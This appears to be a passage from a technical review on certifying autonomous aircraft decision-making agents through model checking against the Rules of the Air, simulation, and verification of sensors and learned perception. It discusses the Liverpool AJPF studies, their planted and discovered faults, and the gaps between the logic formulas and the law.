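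Requiring the performance of the best pilots would avoid this, but Rivera and Dietrich warn that certifying every system to the highest level would make aircraft too expensive for their intended use. They describe an alternative from the standards organisation ASTM, in which each function is assessed separately. Under this approach, a regulator could accept an imperfect system if it made flying safer than the available human options would.

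Aircraft certification already has a milder form of the problem. Manufacturers use highly trained and motivated test pilots, and Patchett and colleagues point out that their decisions may not resemble those of the airline pilot flying on a given day. With software, engineers can check the same decision-maker that will later fly, but a bad plan, once approved, is present in every aircraft that carries the program.

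In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu (2020) studied how US Navy helicopter pilots choose a place to land where there is no prepared site. They interviewed senior officers who qualify helicopter aircraft commanders and followed several junior pilots through the process. From this they derived requirements for an autonomous controller, organised around the Navy's checklist of size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power.

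Costello and Xu then showed the resulting protocol to the same four officers, who all agreed that it adequately represented the behaviour of a fully qualified commander on this task, provided that its assumptions were valid. The standard is what a commander should do. Commanders' actual decisions would be a poorer guide, since several fatal accidents in the previous 15 years had followed bad landing decisions by naval pilots.

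An advantage of this method is that the same people judge the person and the machine. But it rests on the opinions of four officers from one service about one manoeuvre, and Costello and Xu acknowledge that the protocol's assumptions include judgment calls that a qualified commander would have to make.

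## How is an agent model-checked against the Rules of the Air?

The Rules of the Air are written in English for people, but a model checker accepts only formulas. Before the automatic search begins, engineers have to choose rules, translate them into logic, and write both the agent and a simplified environment for it to react to.

### Three rules in a simple model

For the 2011 study, Webster and colleagues wanted rules that matter on a short, ordinary flight and might conflict with one another. They left out rules about specific heights and distances because their model contained neither. The three rules they chose, on head-on encounters, left turns near an aerodrome and clearance to taxi, still needed simplifying. For example, a pilot near an aerodrome may learn from the pattern of traffic, a signal on the ground or a controller that a turn should be to the right, but the study treats all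 of these as a single fact, "told otherwise".

The group first modelled the aircraft's software in PROMELA, the input language of the model checker SPIN. Four processes exchange messages: the Executive, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and an air traffic controller. At arbitrary moments, the sensor unit reports an approaching object or the end of the danger, and the navigation manager requests changes of heading. The controller may grant or refuse clearance to taxi. The model has no map, airframe or second aircraft. SPIN tries the messages in every order the model allows, so it can check how the Executive reacts without simulating the events behind them.

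In the formulas, ∧ means "and".

| Rule | Formula checked in SPIN |
|---|---|
| Head-on | □(object approaching → direction is right) |
| Left turns | □((heading change needed ∧ ¬object approaching ∧ near aerodrome ∧ ¬told otherwise) → ¬direction is right) |
| Clearance | □(taxiing to the runway → taxi clearance received) |

The model satisfied all three formulas, and SPIN checked each in milliseconds. The left-turn formula is weaker than the rule it represents, because it forbids a right turn but does not require a left one. An Executive that ignored every request for a new heading and flew straight would satisfy it.

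In the earlier version of the paper, Webster and colleagues also modelled imperfect sensors. They rebuilt the model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and had the aircraft miss 5 per cent of approaching objects. They then calculated the probability that, throughout a run, the aircraft would be in its avoidance state whenever an object was approaching. The result was 0.867, well below 0.95, probably because one run can contain several encounters and a single miss makes the whole run a failure. The chance of reacting correctly to two independent encounters is 0.95², or about 0.90, and for three it is about 0.86. Such a figure is useful for certification because safety requirements limit how often a failure may occur.

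### The same rules for an agent with beliefs

The PROMELA Executive responds to each message by reflex. The group then wrote a second Executive in Gwendolen, with 44 plans, and checked it in AJPF. The formulas now concern what the agent believes:

- **Head-on:** □(B object approaching → B direction is right)
- **Left turns:** □((B heading change needed ∧ B near aerodrome ∧ ¬B told otherwise) → ¬B direction is right)
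- **Clearance:** □(B taxiing → B taxi clearance given)

The agent satisfied these as well, but each check took minutes or hours. AJPF runs the Gwendolen program in an interpreter written in Java, which runs inside Java PathFinder, a model checker developed at NASA. Even a small step by the agent involves a great many Java instructions.

The head-on formula requires the agent to hold both beliefs at the same moment, and allows no time for a turn. The agent can pass because its avoidance plan sets the direction to the right before recording that an object is approaching. No other plan that Webster and colleagues print adds that belief. If a programmer deleted the avoidance plan, the agent might ignore the sensor unit's warning, never record an approaching object, and still satisfy the formula. A formula that started from the sensor unit's message would catch this mistake.

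### When two rules conflict

Suppose the aircraft is near an aerodrome and needs a new heading when another aircraft approaches head-on. The head-on rule requires a turn to the right, but the rule for aerodromes requires turns to the left. Avoiding a collision matters more than navigation, so the aircraft should turn right.

The SPIN version of the left-turn formula includes this priority, since it applies only when no object is approaching. The AJPF version lacks that condition. If the agent ever held all the relevant beliefs at once, one formula would require it to believe that its direction was to the right and the other would forbid that belief. The agent satisfied both formulas, so it cannot have held all those beliefs at once in any run, perhaps because it records the need for a new heading only when it starts to act on it. Satisfying both formulas therefore does not show how the agent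 resolves the conflict.

The priority in the program depends on a single plan. When the agent has to deal with an approaching object and a request for a new heading together, the correct plan gives it only the goal of dealing with the object. To imitate an ordinary programming mistake, the group changed the plan so that it also added the goal of changing the heading. A run of the faulty program goes like this:

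| Step | Believes an object is approaching? | Believed direction |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is in normal flight near an aerodrome | No | Straight ahead |
| The sensor unit reports an object and the navigation manager asks for a new heading | Not yet recorded | Straight ahead |
| The agent pursues the goal of avoiding the object | Yes | Right |
| The agent pursues the goal of changing heading | Yes | Left |

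The last step violates the head-on formula, and AJPF found the fault when it checked that formula. A tester could easily have missed it, because the aircraft responds correctly to an approaching object or a due heading change alone and goes wrong only when both messages are waiting at once. The model checker reaches that case because the environment model allows every combination of messages.

The group had put this fault in themselves. Finding it shows that the method can work, but not how many unknown faults a check would reveal.

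### The seven rules of 2014

In 2014, Webster and colleagues published 23 properties for a fuller version of the Executive. Seven come from the Rules of the Air and 14 from interviews with experts about airmanship, the judgment expected of a pilot beyond the written rules. Another restates the 500-foot separation rule for an environment model that includes distances, and the last concerns the agent's beliefs about fuel.

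| Rule of the Air | What the formula requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on | If it believes there is an intruder aircraft, it eventually believes it is in the emergency avoidance phase |
| Take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even with a controller's clearance | The same formula |
| Do not fly so close to another aircraft as to create a danger of collision | The same formula |
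| Do not taxi without permission | Three formulas: it does not believe it is taxiing, lining up or taking off unless it believes it has clearance to do so |
| Stay at least 500 feet from people, vessels, vehicles and structures | If it is flying and believes the traffic sensor has raised a 500-foot alert, it eventually believes it is in emergency avoidance |
| Over a congested area, stay 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 600 metres | The same, with a 1,000-foot alert |
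| Do not set off for certain aerodromes in poor weather without radio contact | If it is waiting at the ramp (its parking place) and believes these conditions apply, it stays there |

In symbols, the formula shared by the three collision rules is:

□(B intruder aircraft → ◇B emergency avoidance)

Webster and colleagues consider it adequate for all three because the Executive can respond to an intruder only by entering the avoidance phase. The Planner then works out a route to the right around the other aircraft, and the flight control system flies it. They assume that both systems work correctly and that the sensor detects every intruder.

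Much of the law's content is now in those assumptions. The 2011 formula included a turn to the right, but this one does not specify a direction. It would probably have missed the fault the group planted in 2011, because that aircraft entered emergency avoidance before turning left. The duty to take "all possible measures" has also been reduced to taking the one measure the designers provided. On this reading, an agent with fewer abilities can fulfil the duty more easily.

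The formula also sets no deadline. Suppose the sensor detects an intruder at 20,000 feet, the range used in the simulations, and the two aircraft are flying straight at each other at 160 knots each. They close at about 540 feet a second and meet after about 37 seconds. An agent that entered the avoidance phase after a minute would still satisfy the formula.

### Too lenient and too strict

The formula for the 500-foot rule is longer, because it has to exclude the aircraft's time on the ground:

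□((B 500-foot alert ∧ ¬B waiting at ramp ∧ ¬B taxiing ∧ ¬B taxiing at destination ∧ ¬B taking off ∧ ¬B landing) → ◇B emergency avoidance)

The law prohibits flying too close, but the formula requires only that the agent react to an alert. An aircraft that came within 100 feet of a building and then began to avoid it would satisfy the formula. The formula also depends on the agent receiving alerts, but the Executive reads its traffic sensor only in the cruise and avoidance phases, so it receives no new alerts while approaching an aerodrome to land. The formula can therefore hold during the approach no matter how close other aircraft come.

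The formula for the weather rule has the opposite fault. In it, D is the destination and ∨ means "or":

□((B waiting at ramp ∧ B destination is D ∧ ¬B location is D ∧ B unable to communicate with D ∧ (B visibility is low at D ∨ B cloud is low at D) ∧ D is in a control zone) → □B waiting at ramp)

The law forbids a pilot without radio contact to begin such a flight if the reports and forecasts indicate visibility below 10 km or cloud below 1,500 feet on arrival. Under the second box in the formula, once these conditions have held for even a moment, the aircraft must stay at the ramp for the rest of the run. An agent that waited an hour for the fog to clear and then left lawfully would fail the check. Temporal logic can express a more faithful formula, which would keep the aircraft at the ramp only until the weather improved or the radio worked again. The legal text also begins "Subject to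 paragraph (4)", and the formula leaves out whatever exception that paragraph contains.

The agent passed both checks, so the results did not show that either translation was inexact. Someone has to compare the formulas with the law to find that out. Such an error can be very small. In the earlier version of the 2011 paper, the clearance formula requires that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it does *not* believe it has clearance. The "not" is almost certainly a misprint, since the later version omits it, but an engineer who entered the formula as printed would be checking for the reverse of the rule.

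### A fault nobody had planted

The fault planted in 2011 was artificial, but the 2014 study found a real one. Most of the properties held when the group first checked the Executive, and some did not. One that failed was a piece of housekeeping:

□(B fuel level is L → ◇¬B fuel level is L)

Whenever the agent believes it has a certain amount of fuel, it must eventually drop that belief. The Executive is supposed to delete each fuel reading after using it. If it doesn't, the next reading leaves it with two beliefs about its fuel, and it may use the wrong one to approve a route the aircraft cannot complete.

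AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds, having examined 28 states. The group then reran the check in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at every stage. In the failing state, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh and was waiting at the ramp, and the agent still believed it had 200 litres of fuel.

The group therefore suspected the plans for approach and landing, but these correctly requested a fuel reading and then deleted it. A wider search of the program showed that the agent received a reading three times: before first taxiing, before the approach, and before taxiing to the ramp after landing. It deleted the second and third readings but not the first, so a fault at the start of the mission had caused the error seen near the end.

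The group fixed the fault by adding a single deed, "delete the fuel belief", to a plan that runs after the Planner has returned the first taxi route. They then rechecked the same property.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Violation | No errors |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states | 28 | 365 |
| Java instructions | 564 million | 1.69 billion |
| Peak memory | 107 MB | 70 MB |

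The second check took longer because a model checker can stop at the first violation but must finish the search to report that there are none. According to the time stamps, the second check ended 23 hours after the first.

The fault had not shown up earlier when the same Executive flew in the group's flight simulator, because the simulated aircraft always had enough fuel. With plenty of fuel, the agent makes the same decision whether its reading is outdated or current. The fault would have mattered if the aircraft had been minutes from Sumburgh with too little fuel to approach and land, and the agent had relied on the old reading. Simulation would have exposed it only if somebody had thought to fly that scenario. The model checker could find the fault without a fuel shortage, because the property it checked concerned the agent's belief rather than the consequences of that belief. But somebody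 still had to think of that property, and none of the seven rules taken from the Rules of the Air concerns fuel readings.

### Why a few hundred states took two hours

The clean run explored 365 new states in almost two hours, or about one every 20 seconds. It was slow mainly because the agent program had to run inside the model checker, which took about 4.6 million Java instructions for each new state. The number of states was still small, partly because the group had worked to limit it.

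A program that always behaves the same way gives the checker one path to follow. There are more paths when the environment can respond in different ways, or when parts of the program can run in a different order. The Executive has seven subsystems. If each could send one message at any time, the messages could arrive in 5,040 different orders (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The Executive avoids this by polling each subsystem in turn.

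Engineers can also merge states whose differences don't affect the property being checked. For the rule on clearance, for example, they can treat an aircraft with 200 litres of fuel the same as one with 190. Webster and colleagues cite 1994 work in which Clarke, Grumberg and Long used such abstractions to check a program with more than 10^1300 states. The Liverpool group simplified the environment but not the agent, because they wanted the result to apply to the program that would run. They expected verification times to rise as the agent gained functions, but could not say by how much.

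### Rules that resist translation

The temporal logic used in 2011 could not directly express likelihood, knowledge, expectation or another pilot's intention, and some phrases in the rules are vague. The weather rule refers to reports that it is "reasonably practicable" for the commander to obtain, and the formula leaves that phrase out. Many rules also have an unwritten exception, which is part of airmanship, for cases where obeying them would be dangerous.

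Timing requirements are also hard to express. One rule requires an aircraft that has landed to move clear of the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so". Neither of the operators "always" and "eventually" expresses this. Webster and colleagues suggest the operator "next", so that the agent must begin to leave in the next state, but a program's next state may be a microsecond or a minute away. They also suggest a model checker that handles real time, such as Uppaal or a later version of PRISM. The engineer could then write ◇≤5s, meaning "within five seconds".

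The engineer would still need a reason for choosing five seconds and not ten. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, met this problem when they translated ICAO's procedures for pilots and controllers into formulas with deadlines. They found that the procedures fix what people must do but seldom how quickly. The exception among the duties they translated is the five seconds a pilot has to respond when the aircraft's collision-avoidance system orders a climb or descent. For a pilot's duty to repeat an instruction back to the controller, they chose 30 seconds themselves:

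□(controller orders a descent → ◇≤30s pilot reads the order back)

Webster and colleagues report that Liu, a master's student at Liverpool, translated 60 Rules of the Air into temporal logic in 2012. They take this as further evidence that the method suits aircraft. Liu's work shows that the three rules from 2011 were not the only ones simple enough to translate, but it concentrated on writing the formulas and did not set out to check an agent against them. A formula can also leave out part of the law, as the collision and weather rules show.

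Researchers on automated driving face the same task with traffic law. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), they have translated German rules on safe distances and overtaking, and later on right of way at junctions, into temporal logic with time limits. Some of these logics also measure by how much a car keeps or breaks a rule. Researchers have also developed rulebooks, which set priorities between conflicting rules. A rulebook would state explicitly that avoiding a collision outranks turning left near an aerodrome, a priority that the Liverpool studies express through an exception inside one formula and the wording of one plan.

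Another approach is to learn rules from incidents. *World2Rules* (2026) describes software that derived 15 rules about runway collisions from 300 reports of violations. One rule identifies a collision risk when an aircraft is landing on a runway where another is holding. The rules are short enough for an engineer to read and correspond to known kinds of runway incursion. However, they describe dangerous situations but not what the law requires a pilot to do about them, and they can reflect only the kinds of violation that appear in the reports.

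### From speech to formulas

Luvini and colleagues use their formulas for runtime monitoring, which differs from model checking. A monitor checks one flight against a formula, as it happens or from a recording. It therefore also works for human pilots and controllers, who have no program for a model checker to search. But it can't show that the same crew or agent would follow the rule on another flight.

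Their system transcribes radio calls, uses a language model to turn them into facts such as "the controller orders this aircraft to descend", and combines these with data on the aircraft's movements. To test the logic, they altered 255 events from real traffic, for example by removing a required reply, to produce 1,495 situations with known answers. The monitor classified all of them correctly. They tested the full system on three busy hours at a Pennsylvania airport, in which human annotators had found 12 violations. The best version achieved a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.79, which corresponds to finding 11 of the 12 and raising three false alarms. Some other language models gave much worse results with the same formulas, so interpreting speech seems to be harder than applying the rules.

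Their runway formula is more exact than the Liverpool one because it requires an aircraft on a particular runway to have authorisation for that runway. The Liverpool formula checks only whether the agent believes it has clearance to take off, so an agent with a valid clearance could satisfy it on the wrong runway. The crew of Comair flight 5191 made this kind of mistake in 2006. They had clearance to taxi to runway 22 at Lexington, Kentucky, but took off from the shorter runway 26 and overran it, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. Webster and colleagues rely on the Planner to prevent such mistakes by producing only routes for which the aircraft has clearance.

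Luvini and colleagues believe they are the first to translate pilots' and controllers' obligations into temporal logic. The Liverpool formulas of 2011 already covered a few of the pilot's duties, so their claim is better limited to spoken procedures that involve both parties and set deadlines.

### The route from Soar to CSP

Before the Liverpool studies, the British defence company QinetiQ was working on checking agents for flight clearance. *How to Soar with CSP* (O'Halloran, 2008) outlines a method for agents written in Soar, an established language in which programmers express an agent's behaviour as rules. Like the Liverpool group, O'Halloran wanted a machine to do the verification, in steps small enough to check.

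O'Halloran divides certification into two questions: whether the agent is safe, and whether the finished product does what the agent's design prescribes. The method addresses them in stages:

1. Engineers write the agent in a restricted version of Soar, designed for formal analysis.
2. A prototype translator, Soar2Csp, converts it into CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a mathematical notation for processes that interact.
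3. The model checker FDR2 searches the CSP version for faults, including breaches of "healthiness conditions" that any Soar agent should meet.
4. Engineers implement the checked agent on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits they can configure, in a way that lets them verify the result.

The methods differ mainly in what the model checker examines. AJPF runs the agent program itself, so the Liverpool group did not need a translator whose errors might hide a fault. O'Halloran's method relies on a translation from Soar to CSP, but it follows the agent further, down to the hardware. The Liverpool agent runs on an interpreter and a Java virtual machine, and a fault in either could change what the agent does in flight. AJPF is also a complex program, and Webster and colleagues acknowledge that it would have to pass rigorous qualification before a regulator could accept its results.

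The healthiness conditions, like the Liverpool property on fuel beliefs, concern whether the agent is in working order rather than whether it follows the law. Human pilots don't need an equivalent check that they have forgotten an old fuel reading.

### What has grown since 2014

AJPF is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends Gwendolen for a robot's main decisions partly because AJPF checks the code the robot will run. The paper also suggests translating the formulas back into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with the original requirements. That would help them catch errors such as the second "always" in the weather formula.

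AJPF improved on the first attempts to check BDI programs. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), researchers had earlier translated a restricted form of AgentSpeak, another BDI language, into PROMELA so that SPIN could check it, but this proved inefficient. More recent work translates agents written in the language GOAL for PRISM and a similar tool, Storm. The paper also notes that none of these approaches had specifically dealt with agents that have many goals, which an aircraft on a long flight might well have.

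Recent Gwendolen work has tended to check a smaller part of the system more thoroughly. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) developed a software design for robots that inspect nuclear sites and tried it on a commercial four-wheeled robot. Ordinary navigation software, which they did not verify, drives the robot. A small Gwendolen agent monitors the distance to obstacles and stops the robot if one comes within 5 centimetres. They wrote this requirement in structured English, which the tool FRET translated into temporal logic. They checked the agent in AJPF and used another tool, Dafny, to verify how it connects to the rest of the software.

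The translation and the connections to other software therefore receive more attention than they did in 2014, but the example covers only one safety requirement. The design also suits a ground robot, which is normally safe once it stops, better than an aircraft. An aeroplane in cruise cannot stop, so the agent that protects it would need many of a pilot's abilities. Benjumea and colleagues recommend the design for robots in bounded, structured surroundings.

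*Agentproof* (2026), which covers agents built from language models, reports checking the structure of workflows with 5,000 steps in about 105 milliseconds. Those workflows were artificial, and the ones it collected from practice had only 5 to 12 steps. More importantly, the check examines how the steps connect, not what the language model decides within each step. Its speed therefore cannot be compared directly with that of AJPF, which has to execute the agent's reasoning at every state.

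Engineers now have better tools for writing formulas, adding deadlines and monitoring real traffic. But none of these recent projects checks a pilot-like agent against more than the seven Rules of the Air checked in 2014, and Liu's 60 formulas are still the larger collection.

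## Does a proof about the agent's beliefs show that the aircraft is safe?

Checking the agent against more rules would not prove that the aircraft obeys them, because the formulas describe what the agent believes. The formula that covers the three collision rules, for example, requires an agent that believes there is an intruder to believe eventually that it is in emergency avoidance. For the aircraft to miss the intruder, five things have to happen:

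1. A sensor detects the other aircraft and reports it.
2. The agent records the report as a belief.
3. The agent changes the phase of flight to emergency avoidance.
4. The Planner finds a route that stays clear of the other aircraft.
5. The flight control system flies that route in time.

The formula covers only the third step. If the sensor misses the intruder, the agent never forms the belief, and the formula remains true even if the two aircraft collide.

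Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit in *Verifying autonomous systems*. They leave the control systems to mathematical analysis and simulation, and the sensors and moving parts to real-world tests.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), describe a robot that lifts rubble off trapped people. They could not prove that the robot would ever believe a person was free, because its sensors might never report that the rubble was clear. They did prove that if the robot believes a person is trapped at some position, it eventually intends to free them.

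### What the 2014 proofs take for granted

Webster and colleagues list their assumptions alongside the properties they checked. The main assumptions concern the systems that supply the agent with information or carry out its decisions.

| System | Assumption | Possible result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sensor | It detects every intruder and notifies the agent | The agent does not react |
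| Air traffic control link | It passes on any new instruction when the agent asks | The agent follows an outdated instruction |
| Fuel sensor | It reports the current level | The agent accepts a route the aircraft cannot complete |
| Planner | Its routes avoid other aircraft, and its taxi routes have clearance | The agent approves a dangerous route |
| Flight control system | It carries out each route without error | The aircraft takes off when the agent meant it to taxi |

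Cameron and colleagues used a simulator that supplied exact positions. They warn that realistic measurement errors could lead to many different outcomes, and that inaccurate information could cause the agent to make a catastrophic decision.

A failure to sense and avoid traffic is classed as catastrophic, so it may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose that an aircraft meets another on a collision course once every 1,000 hours, and that every missed detection ends in a collision. The sensor could then miss no more than one intruder in a million. A proof that the agent always responds correctly to the sensor's reports is no evidence that the sensor is this reliable.

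### The 500-foot experiment

One of the 2014 properties required the agent to react to a 500-foot alert, but did not require the aircraft to stay 500 feet away. To check the distance itself, the group needed an environment model with the positions of both aircraft. Webster, Cameron and colleagues first reported this experiment in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (2012).

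They recorded an encounter in the flight simulator and built a simpler version of it in Java, using each aircraft's heading, speed, latitude and longitude. In this version, one intruder approaches head-on and never changes course, and both aircraft stay at the same constant altitude. They also reduced the Executive to the plans it needed to detect and avoid traffic.

The aircraft turns about 10.6 degrees to the right to avoid the intruder, then turns back to the left once the intruder is out of range. The sensor is a placeholder that reports any aircraft within range, whether or not it is on a collision course.

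The group checked this formula:

□¬B separation unsafe

The formula requires that the agent never believe the separation is unsafe. In the model, the agent acquires this belief when the true distance falls below 500 feet, so proving the formula also proves that the distance never falls below 500 feet. This works only because the model links the belief to the true distance. In a real aircraft, a sensor would have to measure the distance, and the belief could be wrong.

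The first check covered a single run with a sensor range of 20,000 feet. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this may look equivalent to a test, but say that the model checker compares every step of the run with a formal requirement and reports the events that led to any failure.

They then had the model checker vary the sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre (3.28-foot) steps. The formula was true for all 1,001 ranges.

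The number of ranges makes this result look stronger than it is. The smallest distance between the aircraft was 944 feet with the shortest sensor range and 1,129 feet with the longest. Both are about 5.6 per cent of the sensor range, so the separation seems to grow in proportion to the range, and checking the values in between adds little. If the same proportion held for shorter ranges, the separation would fall to 500 feet at a sensor range of about 8,900 feet, far below any the group checked.

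### Comparing the model with the simulator

The group then compared the model with the more detailed flight simulator, using a sensor range of 20,000 feet in both.

| Version | Minimum separation | Difference from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with instant turns | 1,129 feet | 309 feet |
| Corrected model, with gradual turns | 929 feet | 109 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet | |

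In the original model, the aircraft changed heading instantly. In the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees a second, so a turn of 10.6 degrees took about 13 seconds, and the aircraft moved out of the intruder's path more slowly than in the model. Adding the turn rate to the model removed 200 feet of the difference. Webster and colleagues suggest that some of the rest may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into the turn, which they left out because of the project's constraints.

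The corrected model still overstated the separation, which is more dangerous than understating it because the model can then pass an aircraft that breaks the rule. In this case the simulated aircraft had 320 feet to spare, but it would have had less with the shortest sensor range. If the simulator's result were again 309 feet below the original model's, the separation would be about 635 feet. After the correction, the group repeated the model check for all the ranges and the formula was still true, but they report a simulator result only for 20,000 feet.

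The comparison improved the model and measured its error, which a model check alone could not do. But the simulator is also a model, and the group had no real flight to compare it with.

### More detail, fewer situations

Webster and colleagues explain why a more detailed environment model may not give a more reliable result. In the simplest model, the traffic sensor has two possible outputs: an intruder is approaching, or it is not. The model checker tries both, so it covers the agent's response to false alarms and to any movement of the other aircraft that would produce either output. But this model contains no distances, so engineers cannot use it to check the 500-foot rule.

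The detailed model contains distances, but the model checker explores only the encounters that engineers put into the model. If the intruder's path never came within sensor range, the model checker would never examine the agent's avoidance plans.

Webster and colleagues recommend several models with different amounts of detail. They also suggest varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading. Combining the 1,001 sensor ranges with 100 speeds and 360 headings would give about 36 million encounters, which would take more than a year to check at one second each.

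Mathematical proof can cover a continuous range of values without trying them one by one. Webster and colleagues cite Platzer and Clarke, who proved that a manoeuvre in which two aircraft circle around each other is always free of collisions. But both aircraft have to carry out the manoeuvre, and the intruder in the 500-foot experiment did not cooperate.

### What a practical test examines together

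In a pilot's practical test, the examiner assesses perception, decision-making and control together. An applicant can fail by not noticing another aircraft, by turning the wrong way, or by choosing the correct turn but losing too much height in it. The examiner does not need a model of the applicant's eyesight or the aircraft's turn rate, because both affect what happens during the flight. The test also exposes problems in how these abilities work together, such as when a pilot looks at a map for so long that a correct decision comes too late.

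Engineers can use a model checker to examine every response the agent might make, but they have to show separately that the rest of the aircraft works.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster judge people by whether they make the safest decision they can with the information they have. This is a reasonable way to decide whether someone is to blame for an accident, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to license them. An examiner would not pass an applicant who never looked out of the window, even if their decisions were sensible given what they had seen.

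### Combining separate proofs

One reply is that engineers can certify each component separately and then combine the results. They write a contract for each component that states what it needs from the others and what it guarantees. If the other components' guarantees meet each component's needs, engineers can prove properties of the whole system. For example, Fisher, Dennis and Webster discuss a robot that searches for people after an earthquake. If its sensors reliably detect people and its motors work, engineers can prove that it will either find a person or search an area that really is empty.

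Dennis develops this approach in a later paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*. One example is a rescue rover that must go to its charger when its battery is low. The proof combines several guarantees:

- The agent that carries out plans asks for a recharge when it believes the battery is low.
- The agent that chooses goals responds by making the charger the destination.
- The route planner includes the destination in every route it suggests.
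- The agent that carries out plans tells the control system to follow the route to the charger.

Dennis and her colleagues checked the agents in AJPF and the route planner with a different method, Event-B. Dennis points out that the proof has a gap, because the contract for the agent that chooses goals applies to any set of positions, but the check in AJPF covered only particular ones.

For an aircraft, the sensor's contract might guarantee that it reports every intruder before it comes within 16,700 feet, and the flight control system's contract might guarantee a minimum turn rate. Engineers could combine these guarantees with limits on the agent's response time and on the intruder's speed and movements to calculate a minimum separation between the aircraft and the intruder. The sensor's guarantee would be the hardest to establish, because no sensor detects everything. Its manufacturer could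 offer only a probability of detection, so the conclusion about the aircraft would also be a probability.

Webster and colleagues respond by combining proof with simulation. Cameron and colleagues planned to add realistic sensor errors to the simulator and run the same scenario many times. This would test the components together, but they warn that engineers might have to investigate billions of scenarios and could still miss a critical failure.

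### Monitoring the assumptions in flight

Engineers can also check during a flight whether their assumptions still hold. Dennis illustrates this with a car's cruise-control agent. It receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions, the model checker has to check all 16 combinations each time the car acts.

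The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which left 10 combinations. The number of states fell from 4,906 to 1,677, and the checking time fell from about 32 minutes to about 8.

To see what would happen if the assumptions were wrong, the researchers removed the part of the program that could overrule a driver who accelerated dangerously. The faulty program failed the check without the assumptions but still passed the check that relied on them. The researchers then ran it in a motorway simulation in which the driver could accelerate at any time. A monitor detected that the driver had broken an assumption and issued a warning.

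A similar monitor could check that an aircraft was turning as fast as the proof assumed. If the agent missed another aircraft, a monitor that relied on the same sensor would be less useful, because it would have no sign of that aircraft either. The monitor would need an independent source of information, such as a second sensor of a different type.

The aircraft would also need a safe response to the warning. Dennis mentions recording the problem for later analysis, handing control to a person or entering a fail-safe mode. Only the last two could help during the flight, and handing over control requires a working data link if the pilot is on the ground.

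### Qualifying the model checker

Even if the assumptions are sound, a regulator still has to know whether to trust the program that performs the check. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards organisation RTCA, is the main guidance for aircraft software. It sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would have worse consequences. A tool needs qualification if engineers use it to replace or automate a required step and do not check its output in another way.

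How much evidence a tool needs for qualification depends on the harm it could do if it were faulty. A tool that generates code could put an error into the aircraft's software, so it faces the strictest requirements. A model checker does not change the software, but it could miss an error. For the most critical software, its requirements are stricter if engineers also use its results to justify skipping other checks.

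DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how formal methods such as model checking can replace some reviews and tests. Engineers must write the requirements in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning. They must show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not. They must also justify the assumptions behind the analysis and still do some tests on the computer that will run the software.

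AJPF has not yet gone through this process. However, DO-178C gives formal methods more attention than the previous edition did, and Webster and colleagues see this as a sign that such evidence is becoming more acceptable.

Qualifying AJPF would make it less likely to miss an error in the agent, but would not correct a poor environment model. The agent passed AJPF's check of the 500-foot rule both before and after the group corrected the turn rate, and a perfect model checker would have produced the same results. DO-333's requirement to justify assumptions is more relevant to errors in the environment model.

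### When the perception is learned

The assumption of accurate sensors is especially hard to justify if the aircraft uses a neural network to recognise traffic in camera images. Engineers cannot read the network's rules for recognising an aircraft the way they can read an agent's plans. Researchers have therefore recently tried to measure the network's errors and include them in the proof.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes the problem in two equations:

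o = g(s, e)

ŝ = h(o)

Here s is the true state of the system, such as its position, and e stands for unpredictable conditions, such as the light. Together they determine the observation o, which might be a camera image. The perception software turns o into an estimate of the state, ŝ. In their 2014 proofs, Webster and colleagues in effect assumed that this estimate was always correct. The 2025 method builds a simplified model of the estimate's errors from sample runs and uses it to derive a safety guarantee for the whole control loop. It then tests whether the guarantee still holds in the setting where the system will operate.

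Another method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. Suppose engineers measure 99 errors in a network's distance estimates and rank them from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th.

A single error limit for all conditions may be too large to be useful. If the network's estimates are wrong by up to 2,000 feet for distant aircraft but only 100 feet for close ones, the single limit would have to be 2,000 feet, which would make it impossible to verify a 500-foot separation. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets separate limits for different regions and merges similar branches of the analysis to keep it manageable. The paper tests the method on a simulated car that climbs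 a hill while a network estimates its position from images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser measurements.

The probabilities are still far from those that aviation requires. With this basic form of conformal prediction, engineers would need at least 999,999,999 measured errors to set a limit that the next error had at most a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding. The guarantee also depends on future conditions resembling those in the sample, so measurements from clear weather would not justify a limit for fog.

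Other researchers model changes in what the camera sees. Many existing methods check what happens if each pixel changes slightly, but a small tilt of the camera can change many pixels by a large amount. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) represent such geometric changes directly. They calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach, and possibly some it could not. If every state in the set is safe, the modeled system is safe. They tested the method on standard control problems.

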